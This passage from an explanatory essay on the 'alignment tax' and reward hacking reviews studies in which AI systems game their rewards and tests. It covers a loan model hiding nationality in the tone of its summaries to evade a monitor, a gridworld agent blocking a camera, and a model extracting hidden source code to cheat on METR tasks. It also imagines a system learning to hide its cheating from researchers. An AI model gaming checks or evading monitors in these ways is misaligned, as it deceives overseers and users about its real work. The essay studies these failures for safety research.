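The size of the gain is hard to generalize to normal coding models. Gemini could already solve many of the problems, so Farquhar and colleagues told it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution, which left room for training to improve it. They acknowledge that this probably affected how the model explored. MONA also can't prevent special-casing, because it takes only a single step, and they list this as a remaining weakness in their setup.

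A second experiment, on loan applications, had a different kind of result. The model first rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The team had biased the correct answers so that they agreed with nationality every time but with the applicant's finances only 70% of the time.

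With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, without triggering the monitor. When the team switched only the nationalities, the model's score fell sharply. MONA's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and its score was roughly the best possible without that information.

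The loan experiment was designed so that finances alone would match about 70 of every 100 answers, and nationality would match all of them. Ignoring nationality could therefore lose up to 30 matches per 100. If matching the answers counts as useful work, MONA had a positive tax on the task goal and improved only the whole goal, which includes treating applicants fairly. Proxy reward was lower and behaviour was better in both the coding and loan experiments, but only the coding experiment shows a gain in useful work.

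MONA's results also depend on the overseer. In a third experiment, the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole on a small grid. The episode ends when a camera detects the box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in for nearly twice the reward. Agents that planned one step at a time didn't learn this exploit, but agents that planned further ahead did. When the team added noise to the overseer's approval, agents needed a longer planning horizon to complete the task. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons led to good performance without the exploit.

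The approval also had to be based on a forecast rather than an observed result. In one version of the loan experiment, the team let a fixed copy of the model finish the task and based approval on the result. The model soon learned to hide nationality in its summaries again, because this influenced the copy's decision and therefore the approval.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think developers can still detect most reward hacking. They also expect MONA to rule out some excellent strategies, such as AlphaGo's 37th move in a Go match it won against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. In Go the reward is winning, which is exactly what the designers want, so MONA would only have made AlphaGo worse.

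### Training aids that left the exploit in place

Some proposed remedies try to help the system discover something better instead of restricting the exploit. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested several of these in text versions of the gridworlds. They trained open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward and recorded the hidden score.

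In the boat race, the models learned to step back and forth over one tile. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, while completing laps would have scored about 50. They found the exploit almost immediately and never tried a full lap, so training had no better behavior to reinforce.

In the supervisor grid, more detailed feedback on individual steps didn't change the outcome. A prompt urging the model to explore delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it, and a longer record of past moves didn't help either. A small bonus for varied outputs made no difference in either grid, and a bonus ten times as large made the outputs incoherent. Every run also included a light KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, which didn't prevent the exploit. Çağatan and Zhao didn't vary this weight, so their results don't show what a heavier penalty would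 have done.

The gap between the two scores can grow even as performance on the intended goal improves. In the supervisor grid, the largest model reached about 40 on the visible reward and 25 on the hidden score. An agent that crossed the penalised tile in every unsupervised episode would show the same gap of 15, since it would avoid a 30-point deduction half of the time. Before training, the models had scored near the bottom on both measures, with no such gap, so training raised both scores but raised the visible reward more.

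Without any training, Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored −19.94 on the boat race's visible reward and −9.06 on the hidden score. When Çağatan and Zhao told it that its objective was to complete laps, the scores rose to 6.82 and 21.96, so the instruction had a negative tax on both measures. This is possible because the model started far below the highest visible reward, so the subset theorem doesn't apply. A related model that reasons at length before acting had a hidden score of 48.42 without the instruction.

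The same study also found that a model can get a good hidden score by accident. In a grid that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, one model scored close to the maximum because it treated the switch-off tile as an item to collect.

### Better than the base policy, or only less bad

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking relative to a base policy. A proxy must correlate with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. A policy trained on that proxy is reward hacking only if its true reward falls below the base policy's. This threshold is practical because a developer whose trained system falls below it would have done better to keep the base policy.

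They then proved a lower bound on the improvement in the true reward. Let r be the correlation under the base policy. Let ΔP be the increase in the proxy reward and ΔT the increase in the true reward, each divided by its standard deviation under the base policy. Then

$$\Delta T \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta P - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how much the new policy's pattern of situations and actions differs from the base policy's. The bound comes from standardising both rewards and subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, and its variance under the base policy is 1 − r². A policy with divergence χ² can raise the average of this remainder by at most the square root of (1 − r²)χ². Any further increase in the proxy must come from the true reward.

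Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations. If χ² is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the same increase in the proxy guarantees only that the true reward hasn't fallen by more than about 0.38 standard deviations, so the developer can't rule out that it fell.

The bound depends on the situations the policy reaches as well as the actions it takes in them. The KL penalty used in language-model training compares only action probabilities, and small differences in these can accumulate. Suppose a controller chooses between two insulin doses, and the base policy gives the lower dose half of the time. A new policy that gives it 60% of the time has a KL divergence of only 0.02 at each decision. But over 100 decisions, the new policy gives the lower dose about 60 times, and the base policy gives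 it at least that many times in less than 3% of cases. The patient's blood sugar could reach levels that the base policy almost never produces. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty on action probabilities can provide a general guarantee like theirs.

For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, because its answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to diverge as language models hold longer conversations and use tools.

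The χ² divergence also penalises rare behaviour more heavily than the KL divergence does. If a new policy makes a response 1,000 times more likely than before, the KL divergence gives that response a weight of about 7 (the natural logarithm of 1,000), while the χ² divergence gives it a weight of about 1,000.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in five settings:

- In the traffic task from Pan and colleagues' study, the proxy is average speed and the true reward depends on commuting times.
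- A simulated government chooses pandemic restrictions, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- A controller gives insulin to a simulated patient. The true reward is the patient's health and the proxy emphasises the cost of insulin, which reverses the roles they had in Pan and colleagues' version.
- A chatbot trains on a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion provides the gold reward.
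- A robot in one of the gridworlds should water tomatoes, but it also earns proxy reward for standing where every plant looks watered.

The table gives the true reward in each setting, including the best result with a KL penalty on actions and the best with an alternative penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin scores are in thousands. The last rows show the other experiments that compared a system with and without a measure.

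| Experiment | Measure | Base policy | Without the measure | With the measure | Tax on withheld score | Tax on optimised reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues, traffic | KL, actions | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −56.05 | Plotted only |
| | χ², situations and actions | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −56.23 | Plotted only |
| Pandemic | KL, actions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −17.37 | Plotted only |
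| | KL, situations | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −19.33 | Plotted only |
| Insulin | KL, actions | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −525.6 | Plotted only |
| | χ², situations and actions | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −551.4 | Plotted only |
| Chatbot | KL, responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | −7.65 | Plotted only |
| | χ², responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | −7.78 | Plotted only |
| Tomatoes | KL, actions | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | −3.98 | Plotted only |
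| | χ², situations and actions | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | −6.82 | Plotted only |
| Gao and colleagues, chatbot | KL, at equal drift | 0 | Same | Same | 0 | Negative |
| Farquhar and colleagues, coding | MONA | – | Lower | Higher | Negative | Positive |
| Farquhar and colleagues, loans | MONA | – | Uses nationality | Ignores nationality | Negative (whole goal) | Positive |
| Çağatan and Zhao, boat race | Stating the goal | – | −9.06 | 21.96 | −31.02 | −26.76 |

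Every penalty in Laidlaw and colleagues' rows has a large negative tax, mostly because the unconstrained policy did so badly. This is clearest in the insulin task, where the KL penalty on actions has a tax of −525.6 but produced a policy slightly worse than the base policy. In the pandemic task, the policy trained with the same kind of penalty beat the base policy by 0.06, which is no more than the typical variation between runs. The penalty prevented the damage from training in both tasks, but training still brought no clear improvement over the base policy.

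In the other three tasks, the KL penalty on actions or responses beat the base policy. Penalties that took account of the situations a policy reaches beat it in all four tasks where the team tested them. Compared with training directly on the true reward, the best penalty achieved about 84% of the improvement over the base policy in the traffic task and 86% in the insulin task, but only 21% in the pandemic task.

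On the tomato grid, the penalised policy scored 9.17 and the policy trained on the true reward scored 8.54, so training on the true reward must have fallen short of the optimum. The base policy may have helped the penalised one. The team had made the base policy by training on the true reward and then adding random actions, so staying close to it gave the learner information about the goal that the proxy didn't contain. The other base policies also contained useful knowledge, as they imitated a standard model of human driving, an established insulin controller, and a mixture of real and hand-written pandemic policies.

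These figures are also for the best penalty strength the team found, judged by the true reward. In the chatbot task, they tried nine strengths of KL penalty. Seven gave a higher true reward than training without a penalty, but only two beat the base policy. With χ² penalties, five of the nine beat it. A developer who can't measure the true reward could easily choose a strength that has a negative tax and still leaves the chatbot worse than before training. The theory suggests a strength based on the correlation r, but estimating r also requires some knowledge of the true reward.

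Even the successful chatbots improved only slightly. When another language model compared their answers with the base policy's, the typical chatbot trained with the χ² penalty won 52.8% of the time, and the typical one trained with the KL penalty won 51.5%. One of the five KL runs won only 11.9%, despite using the best penalty strength.

Laidlaw and colleagues also adjusted their training settings so that the unconstrained policies would reward hack. This suits a test of remedies but exaggerates the tax a developer should expect elsewhere. They compared their penalties with the base policy, the end of unconstrained training and training on the true reward, but not with an unconstrained run stopped at its best point. In the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, training started from the base policy, so a developer could match the base policy's score by not training at all. Some penalties beat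 that score, but an unpenalised run might also have beaten it before it began to exploit the proxy, as the runs in Gao and colleagues' experiments did.

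## Which measure do published estimates use?

Most published estimates of the alignment tax use benchmark scores, which differ from both the reward that training optimised and what the designer wanted. Most also compare the safer model with an earlier version of itself, instead of with a model that had equal training without the safety part. Changing either the measure or the baseline can turn a tax into a gain, or the reverse.

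### One model, with and without a prompt

The simplest baseline is the same model without the safety measure. Askell and colleagues could use it because their measure was a prompt, about 4,600 words long. On two sets of Python problems, HumanEval and QuixBugs, the smaller models did much worse with the prompt, but the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt caused a small loss that hardly varied with model size. The sign of the tax therefore depended on both the test and the size of the model.

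The two conditions differed in more than safety, because when the team included the prompt, they also presented each problem as a message from a human to an assistant. They suggest that the prompt confused the smaller models, but a long prompt about something else might have confused them too. On Lambada, formatting changes altered scores much more than the prompt did, so the small tax there matters less than an arbitrary choice of test format.

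Askell and colleagues also collected about 6,000 judgments from contractors who talked to pairs of models and picked the more helpful and honest answer. These judgments are much closer to the intended goal than a coding score is, but they can't be used to calculate an alignment tax because the comparison had no unprompted baseline. The team left it out because a model without a prompt would be very unlikely to keep to the format of a conversation. Contractors seemed to like a shorter prompt less than the full one. About 53% of the time, they preferred the prompted model to a copy trained to behave as if it had the prompt.

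### Language tests and people's preferences

InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on public tests including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, French-to-English translation, and HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters nevertheless preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and still did 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt, which contains examples to help it follow instructions. On tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

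The team attributes the split between tests and preferences partly to public tests favouring tasks that a computer can mark. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' use of OpenAI's models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Suppose that alignment training lowers scores by 5 points on the first group, raises them by 5 points on the second and leaves the rest unchanged. A benchmark suite covering only the first group would show a tax of +5. Weighted by customers' use, the tax is 0.18 × 5 − 0.57 × 5, or about −2.

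Ouyang and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-3 on two large collections of public language tasks, FLAN and T0. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Training on benchmark-like tasks evidently didn't give customers what they wanted.

Human preference also differs from the proxy reward. The 85% preference figure for InstructGPT comes from people judging answers to new prompts, while its reward model predicted its own labelers' choices with only about 72% accuracy. Raters who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the result doesn't depend on the tastes of the labelers who did.

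The proxy reward and the benchmark scores could also change independently. When the team mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, the benchmark losses shrank and the reward hardly fell. A heavier KL penalty lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD. A developer who knew only the tax on the reward could not have inferred the tax on the benchmarks.

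With pretraining text mixed into its reinforcement learning, InstructGPT scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, which is a negative tax on that test, but it still scored lower on the reading tests and translation. The HellaSwag gain is hard to attribute to alignment, because InstructGPT received eight pretraining examples for every episode of reinforcement learning, and GPT-3 received no such extra training. A GPT-3 trained further on the same text would be a better baseline.

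Other studies also report a gain on one measure and a loss on another. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first comprehensive study of the alignment tax. They found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. According to *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026), they measured the trade-off between alignment reward and task performance, and got the best results by averaging the weights of the models before and after alignment. They therefore scored both the reward and the tasks, but the "tax" was the loss on the tasks.

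Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, define an alignment tax as a rise in preference accompanied by worse performance on other language tasks. They used a proxy reward built from simple features such as length and relevance, a gold reward from a model with 34 billion parameters, and SuperNI, a collection of language tasks, but measured the tax only with SuperNI.

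This definition leaves out some failures. When Kim and Seo rewarded length alone, the gold reward rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 training steps and then fell steadily, while the proxy reward kept rising. If such a model also got worse on SuperNI, it would still have no alignment tax under this definition, because preference hadn't risen. Kim and Seo improved preference, with only a small loss on other tasks, by rewarding long, relevant answers to open-ended questions and answers close to a reference for factual ones.

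### Before and after safety training

Recent work on *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, often uses the term "safety tax". In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training Qwen-32B-instruct on worked reasoning. They trained it to refuse harmful requests using either SafeChain, which contains long reasoning, or DirectRefusal, which pairs a short, fixed thought with an immediate refusal. Each dataset has 1,000 examples.

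The measure was the average score on three mathematics and science benchmarks. The baseline was s1.1-32B before safety training, but the same results also allow a comparison with the original Qwen model.

| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers | Tax against s1.1-32B | Tax against Qwen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 40.8 | 16.7% | – | – |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4 | 60.4% | – | – |
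| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8% | +7.1 | −15.6 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8% | +30.9 | +8.3 |

The SafeChain model has a positive alignment tax compared with the reasoning model and a negative one compared with Qwen. The negative figure comes from the reasoning training, which added 22.6 points before safety training began. The SafeChain model scored higher than Qwen but gave harmful answers almost twice as often.

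The +7.1 is less reliable than it looks because one of the three benchmarks, AIME24, has only 30 questions. The model's score on it fell from 40% to 30%, so three questions account for almost half of the tax. But scores also fell on the other two benchmarks, and the DirectRefusal loss is far too large to dismiss for this reason.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of safety, because Huang and colleagues trained each model for five passes over its 1,000 examples but had no model that received the same training on harmless material. DirectRefusal may have damaged reasoning mainly by teaching the model to think briefly. A control trained on 1,000 harmless questions, with equally short thoughts, would test this. Shorter reasoning doesn't always cause damage, however. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites another study in which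 safety training with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off.

With such a control, one can split the before-and-after difference into two parts:

$$M_{\text{before}} - M_{\text{safe}} = (M_{\text{before}} - M_{\text{control}}) + (M_{\text{control}} - M_{\text{safe}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of additional training, and the second is the tax against an equally trained model. The brackets can have opposite signs, as in these two invented cases:

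| Case | Before | Control | Safe | Tax against the earlier model | Tax against the control |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Extra training helps | 40 | 60 | 55 | −15 | +5 |
| Extra training hurts | 63 | 50 | 56 | +7 | −6 |

Researchers who rely on a before-and-after comparison can wrongly attribute to the safety measure either a gain that came from ordinary training or damage that any fine-tuning of that kind would have done. Huang and colleagues' results could reflect such damage, though nothing in their experiment shows that they do.

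Huang and colleagues' tests on other models also make a single figure for the tax hard to defend. After training on SafeChain, a DeepSeek reasoning model lost only 1 point on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They suspect the loss was small because a larger DeepSeek model had produced the SafeChain data, so the examples resembled the model's own reasoning. A third model, LIMO, lost 8 points, but its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Since LIMO became no safer, its loss shouldn't count as a safety tax. The SafeChain paper had reported that training on the same dataset improved reasoning on some benchmarks, which would be a negative tax.

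Some definitions leave no room for a negative result. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method for training safer reasoning models, calculates the change in reasoning performance from the model before safety alignment. If performance falls, the size of the fall is the tax, and if it rises, the method records no tax. In symbols, this is

$$\text{safety tax} = \max(0,\ M_{\text{before}} - M_{\text{safe}})$$

If a safety measure lowers one test score by 4 points and raises another by 4, the signed taxes average zero. This definition counts the gain as 0, so the average tax is 2. Researchers who average such figures over many tests will find a tax even where gains and losses cancel out. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* goes further and defines the safety tax as safety fine-tuning that "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. It therefore assumes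 that the tax is positive, though researchers should test whether it is.

### A baseline with equal training

A better baseline requires a second training run. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power. They trained the first entirely on OpenAI's standard mix of reinforcement learning data. For the second, they used 95% of the computing power on that mix and 5% on synthetic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks.

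The second model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour that were separate from its training data. It also scored higher on all four measures of capability:

| Test | Standard training | With 5% trait data | Tax | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA (science) | 71.5 | 76.2 | −4.7 | −7.1 to −2.2 |
| HMMT (mathematics) | 66.2 | 71.0 | −4.8 | −10.7 to +1.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4 | 30.5 | −7.1 | −9.4 to −4.8 |
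| Instruction following | 16.4 | 17.6 | −1.2 | −5.9 to +3.5 |

The negative taxes on GPQA and SWE-Bench Pro are statistically clear, while the other two could easily be due to chance. Jagadeesh and colleagues claim only that they found no evidence of lost capability. Of these estimates, their result is the strongest evidence for a negative tax on benchmarks, because the extra training that complicates the InstructGPT comparison can't explain the difference.

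The new conversations themselves might explain the gains on GPQA and SWE-Bench Pro. They covered twelve fields, including mathematics, science and engineering, and practice on them could help with the tests whatever behaviour the reward favoured. The team trained a suitable control, a third model that saw the same conversations but was rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on a selection of the alignment and health tests, so the gains there probably came from the trait rewards. But the team published no capability scores for this model, so it is unclear whether the trait rewards also produced the gains on GPQA and SWE-Bench Pro. Two runs of the same recipe can also differ by chance, and the error bars in the paper's charts cover only variation across test questions.

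If the gains are real, they could come from a constraint correcting a flawed proxy. Standard training may have taught the standard model to game its coding rewards, and the trait data may have discouraged this. The model with trait data did score better on several tests of reward hacking, but in a separate analysis of coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, it misbehaved almost as often as the standard model (47.3% vs. 49.7%). The capability table also omits the reward from standard training, so readers can't check whether the proxy reward fell while the benchmark scores rose.

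The four tests would miss some losses to users. In everyday conversations, the model's refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. If all the additional refusals were of harmless requests, users would lose 12 useful answers per 1,000 requests, and GPQA would not measure that loss. On 16 tests built from real users' data, the model with trait data scored higher on 14, and its average over all 16 was 3.6 points higher. Those tests cover deception, hacking and safety as well as usefulness, so they are closer to the whole goal than to the task goal.

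One experiment in the same study used a different baseline. The team trained models to give bad medical advice and measured how far their behaviour deteriorated. The model trained with trait data deteriorated less than the baseline, a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't tell whether the trait data caused this resistance or whether a lot of reinforcement learning of any kind would have.

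### The estimates side by side

A positive sign in this table means that the safer model scored lower.

| Study | Safety measure | Baseline | Yardstick | Result | Sign of tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | Assistant prompt | Same model, no prompt | HumanEval, QuixBugs | Plotted only | Positive for small models, negative at 13B and 52B |
| | Assistant prompt | Same model, no prompt | Lambada | Plotted only | Positive |
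| Ouyang and colleagues | Human feedback | GPT-3 | SQuAD, DROP, HellaSwag, translation | Lower on all four | Positive |
| | Human feedback and pretraining text | GPT-3 | HellaSwag | Higher | Negative |
| | Human feedback and pretraining text | GPT-3 | Raters' preference | Preferred 85% of the time | Negative |
| | Human feedback and pretraining text | GPT-3 with few-shot prompt | Raters' preference | Preferred 71% of the time | Negative |
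| Lin and colleagues | Human feedback | Model before it | Translation, reading, question answering | Lower | Positive |
| Kim and Seo | Training on a preference reward | Model before it | SuperNI | Lower, by definition | Positive |
| Huang and colleagues | SafeChain | Reasoning model before it | Average of three benchmarks | +7.1 | Positive |
| | DirectRefusal | Reasoning model before it | Average of three benchmarks | +30.9 | Positive |
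| Jagadeesh and colleagues | 5% trait data | Equally trained model | GPQA | −4.7 | Negative |
| | 5% trait data | Equally trained model | HMMT | −4.8 | Negative, not significant |
| | 5% trait data | Equally trained model | SWE-Bench Pro | −7.1 | Negative |
| | 5% trait data | Equally trained model | Instruction following | −1.2 | Negative, not significant |

All six studies measured lost capability by test scores. This matches Young's account, in which researchers measure the tax as the difference in benchmark scores before and after alignment. Several of the studies also measured reward or preference, but they counted it as the benefit of alignment rather than as part of the tax, so an improvement in giving users what they want could never show up as a negative tax.

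Four of the six prominent studies compared the aligned model with an earlier model. Askell and colleagues avoided unequal training by using a prompt, and only Jagadeesh and colleagues matched the amount of training. The six studies aren't a random sample, so these counts don't show how common each practice is in the field. Jagadeesh and colleagues found no tax, but their safety measure was also quite different from training a model to refuse, so the better baseline may not be what changed the sign of the tax.

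### A tax rate without a sign

Young set out to replace informal estimates with a mathematical definition. A language model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that one direction in this space, v, makes the model safer, and that another, c, improves a chosen capability. Both have length 1. Alignment training shifts the point by δ, which can be no longer than a budget B. The changes in safety and capability are then

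$$\Delta_S = v \cdot \delta, \qquad \Delta_C = c \cdot \delta$$

The direction c can come from any capability metric that is differentiable, meaning that it changes smoothly enough to have a slope. It points the way in which that metric rises fastest. For a single capability, Young's tax rate is the square of the overlap between the two directions:

$$\tau = (v \cdot c)^2$$

Squaring removes the sign. If B is 1 and training uses the whole budget for safety, then δ = v and capability changes by v · c.

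| Overlap v · c | Angle between directions | Change in capability | Alignment tax | Young's tax rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| +0.5 | 60° | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 120° | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.25 |

The tax rate is 0.25 in both the first and last rows, even though making the model safer makes it more capable in the first row and less capable by the same amount in the last.

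Young's account of the extreme case has the same problem. When the angle is zero, the safety and capability directions are identical and the tax rate is 1. Young's formula gives Δ_S = Δ_C at that angle, so safety and capability rise together, yet Young calls this a linear, unavoidable trade-off in which any gain in safety requires a loss of capability. That description fits an angle of 180°, where the tax rate is also 1.

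This matters because Young proposes measuring the directions before alignment training and using τ to predict which capabilities will decline most. A capability with an overlap of +0.5 would rank level with one at −0.5 on the list of likely losses, although the formula for Δ_C predicts that the first will improve. The ranking would work only if safety training reduced every capability on the list.

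The sign of the overlap does matter elsewhere in the theory. Young's "negative tax" result describes how a planned gain in capability changes the largest possible gain in safety. With an overlap of +0.5 and a budget of 1, safety can rise by at most 0.87 if capability stays fixed, but by up to 0.98 if capability rises by 0.3. With an overlap of −0.5, the same rise in capability lowers the limit to 0.68. But this result treats the capability gain as a means of increasing safety, whereas a negative alignment tax is a performance gain that comes from the safety measure.

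A simple fix is to replace the square with −v · c, the tax per unit of budget that training uses purely for safety. This gives −0.5 and +0.5 in the two cases. A developer would need to calculate it separately for each capability, because Young's combined rate for several capabilities can't have a sign either. That rate measures how much of v lies in the space spanned by the capabilities' directions, and that space contains the opposite of every direction in it.

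Even with the sign restored, the definition doesn't specify which measure to use, because c depends on the metric the researcher picks. A count of correct answers on a benchmark isn't differentiable, so a researcher would have to replace it with a smooth substitute, which is even further from the intended goal. Young acknowledges that the theory describes only small changes to a model and takes the safety direction as given.

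The alignment tax can be positive on the proxy reward and negative on the intended goal even when the two mostly agree. Suppose the direction that raises the proxy fastest is 120° from the safety direction, and the direction that raises the goal fastest is 60° from it on the same side. These two directions are 60° apart, so moving in the proxy's direction also raises the goal. Moving one unit towards safety lowers the proxy by 0.5 and raises the goal by 0.5, with each measured in units of its own steepest rise. The alignment tax is therefore +0.5 on the proxy and −0.5 on the goal, while Young's tax rate is 0.25 for both.

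## How can performance on the intended goal be measured?

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol handled software tasks. METR uses the *50% time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR's estimate was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating.

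METR (2026) defined cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

| Scoring of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
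|---|---:|---:|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discarded | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Successes | Over 270 | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating runs left it with no data for several informative long tasks, and it had few long tasks to begin with. According to the technology news site The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

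METR didn't test a rule against cheating, but its figures show how much the apparent tax of such a rule could vary with the scoring method. If a rule turned every cheating run into an honest failure, the time horizon with the rule would be 11.3 hours under all three scoring methods, because there would be no cheating left to score. The tax would be zero if METR counted cheating as failure, about 60 hours if it discarded the cheating runs, and over 258 hours if it counted cheating as success. If the model instead solved some of those tasks honestly and its time horizon reached 20 hours, the taxes would be −8.7, 51 and over 250 hours, respectively.

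When measuring a tax on the task goal, it is usually best to count cheating as failure, because a customer who receives a copied answer still doesn't have working software. Discarding the runs with cheating can be badly misleading. In the example of the hundred programs, the agent without the rule special-cased 40 programs and wrote 55 that worked. Discarding the 40 leaves a success rate of 55 out of 60, or 92%, compared with 68% under the rule. The rule would appear to have a tax of 24 percentage points, even though the agent wrote 13 more working programs under it.

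Counting cheating as failure works only if researchers catch the cheating. Suppose a system honestly solves 50 of 100 tasks and cheats on 20. Researchers catch every case, so it scores 50. Under a new rule, the system learns to hide its cheating, and researchers miss 15 of the 20 cases. The score rises to 65, for a tax of −15, although the system does no more useful work. METR raised a similar concern that future models might show fewer bad tendencies because they have learned to evade detection.

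### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Nobody can observe performance on the intended goal directly. Researchers have to estimate it from tests, ratings or results in use, and each of these is another proxy. But an imperfect measure can still give the right tax. If e is the amount by which a measure M overstates performance on the goal, then

$$\text{tax}(M) = \text{tax}(\text{goal}) + (e_{\text{without}} - e_{\text{with}})$$

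where "without" and "with" refer to the safety constraint. If the measure overstates both systems by the same amount, the errors cancel. In the example of the hundred programs, the visible tests overstated the number of working programs by 40 without the rule and by 2 with it. The tax on the tests was therefore −13 + 38 = +25. To judge a measure, a researcher needs to know when it errs in each direction and whether the constraint changes how often that happens.

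| Measure | Scores too high when | Scores too low when |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Incomplete, memorised or cheating work passes | Correct work differs from what the tests expect |
| Human preference | An answer is wrong but persuasive | An answer is right but unwelcome or hard to check |
| Gold reward model | It approves answers that people wouldn't want | It penalises answers that people would want |
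| Expert review | The expert misses a fault | The expert rejects usable work over matters of taste |
| Results in use | Something else caused the improvement | People haven't yet learned to use the system well |

### Tests that pass bad work

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An AI agent writes a patch (a change to the code) for each problem, and the patch succeeds if it passes automated tests. METR (2026) asked four people who maintain three of these projects to review 296 AI-written patches as they would real contributions. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

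Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among reviewers. On average, the agents' success rate was 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests. Some patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and some were untidy or ignored the project's conventions.

The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers also rejected some human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They reviewed 47 such patches and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each agent's approval rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%. Without this adjustment, the average gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' approval rate was 35 percentage points.

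This gap wouldn't affect the measured tax if it were the same with and without the safety measure. METR didn't test a safety measure, but it found that the reasons for rejection varied between models. For instance, GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. A safety measure that changed how carefully an agent wrote code could also change the gap. METR also cautions that its agents had only one attempt at each problem, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, so the gap doesn't show a fixed limit on what agents can do.

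METR's *Research Update* (2025) found an even larger gap in a smaller study. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks from two open-source projects. METR reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions and found none that the projects could accept without more work. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor or missing documentation. METR roughly estimated that fixing a passing submission would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time a person needed for the whole task.

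The agent never saw the tests, so it couldn't have tailored its code to them, and METR excluded runs in which it had found the human solution online. The tests didn't cover some of what the maintainers wanted. A measure can therefore overstate performance on the goal even when no system has gamed it.

### Tests that reject good work

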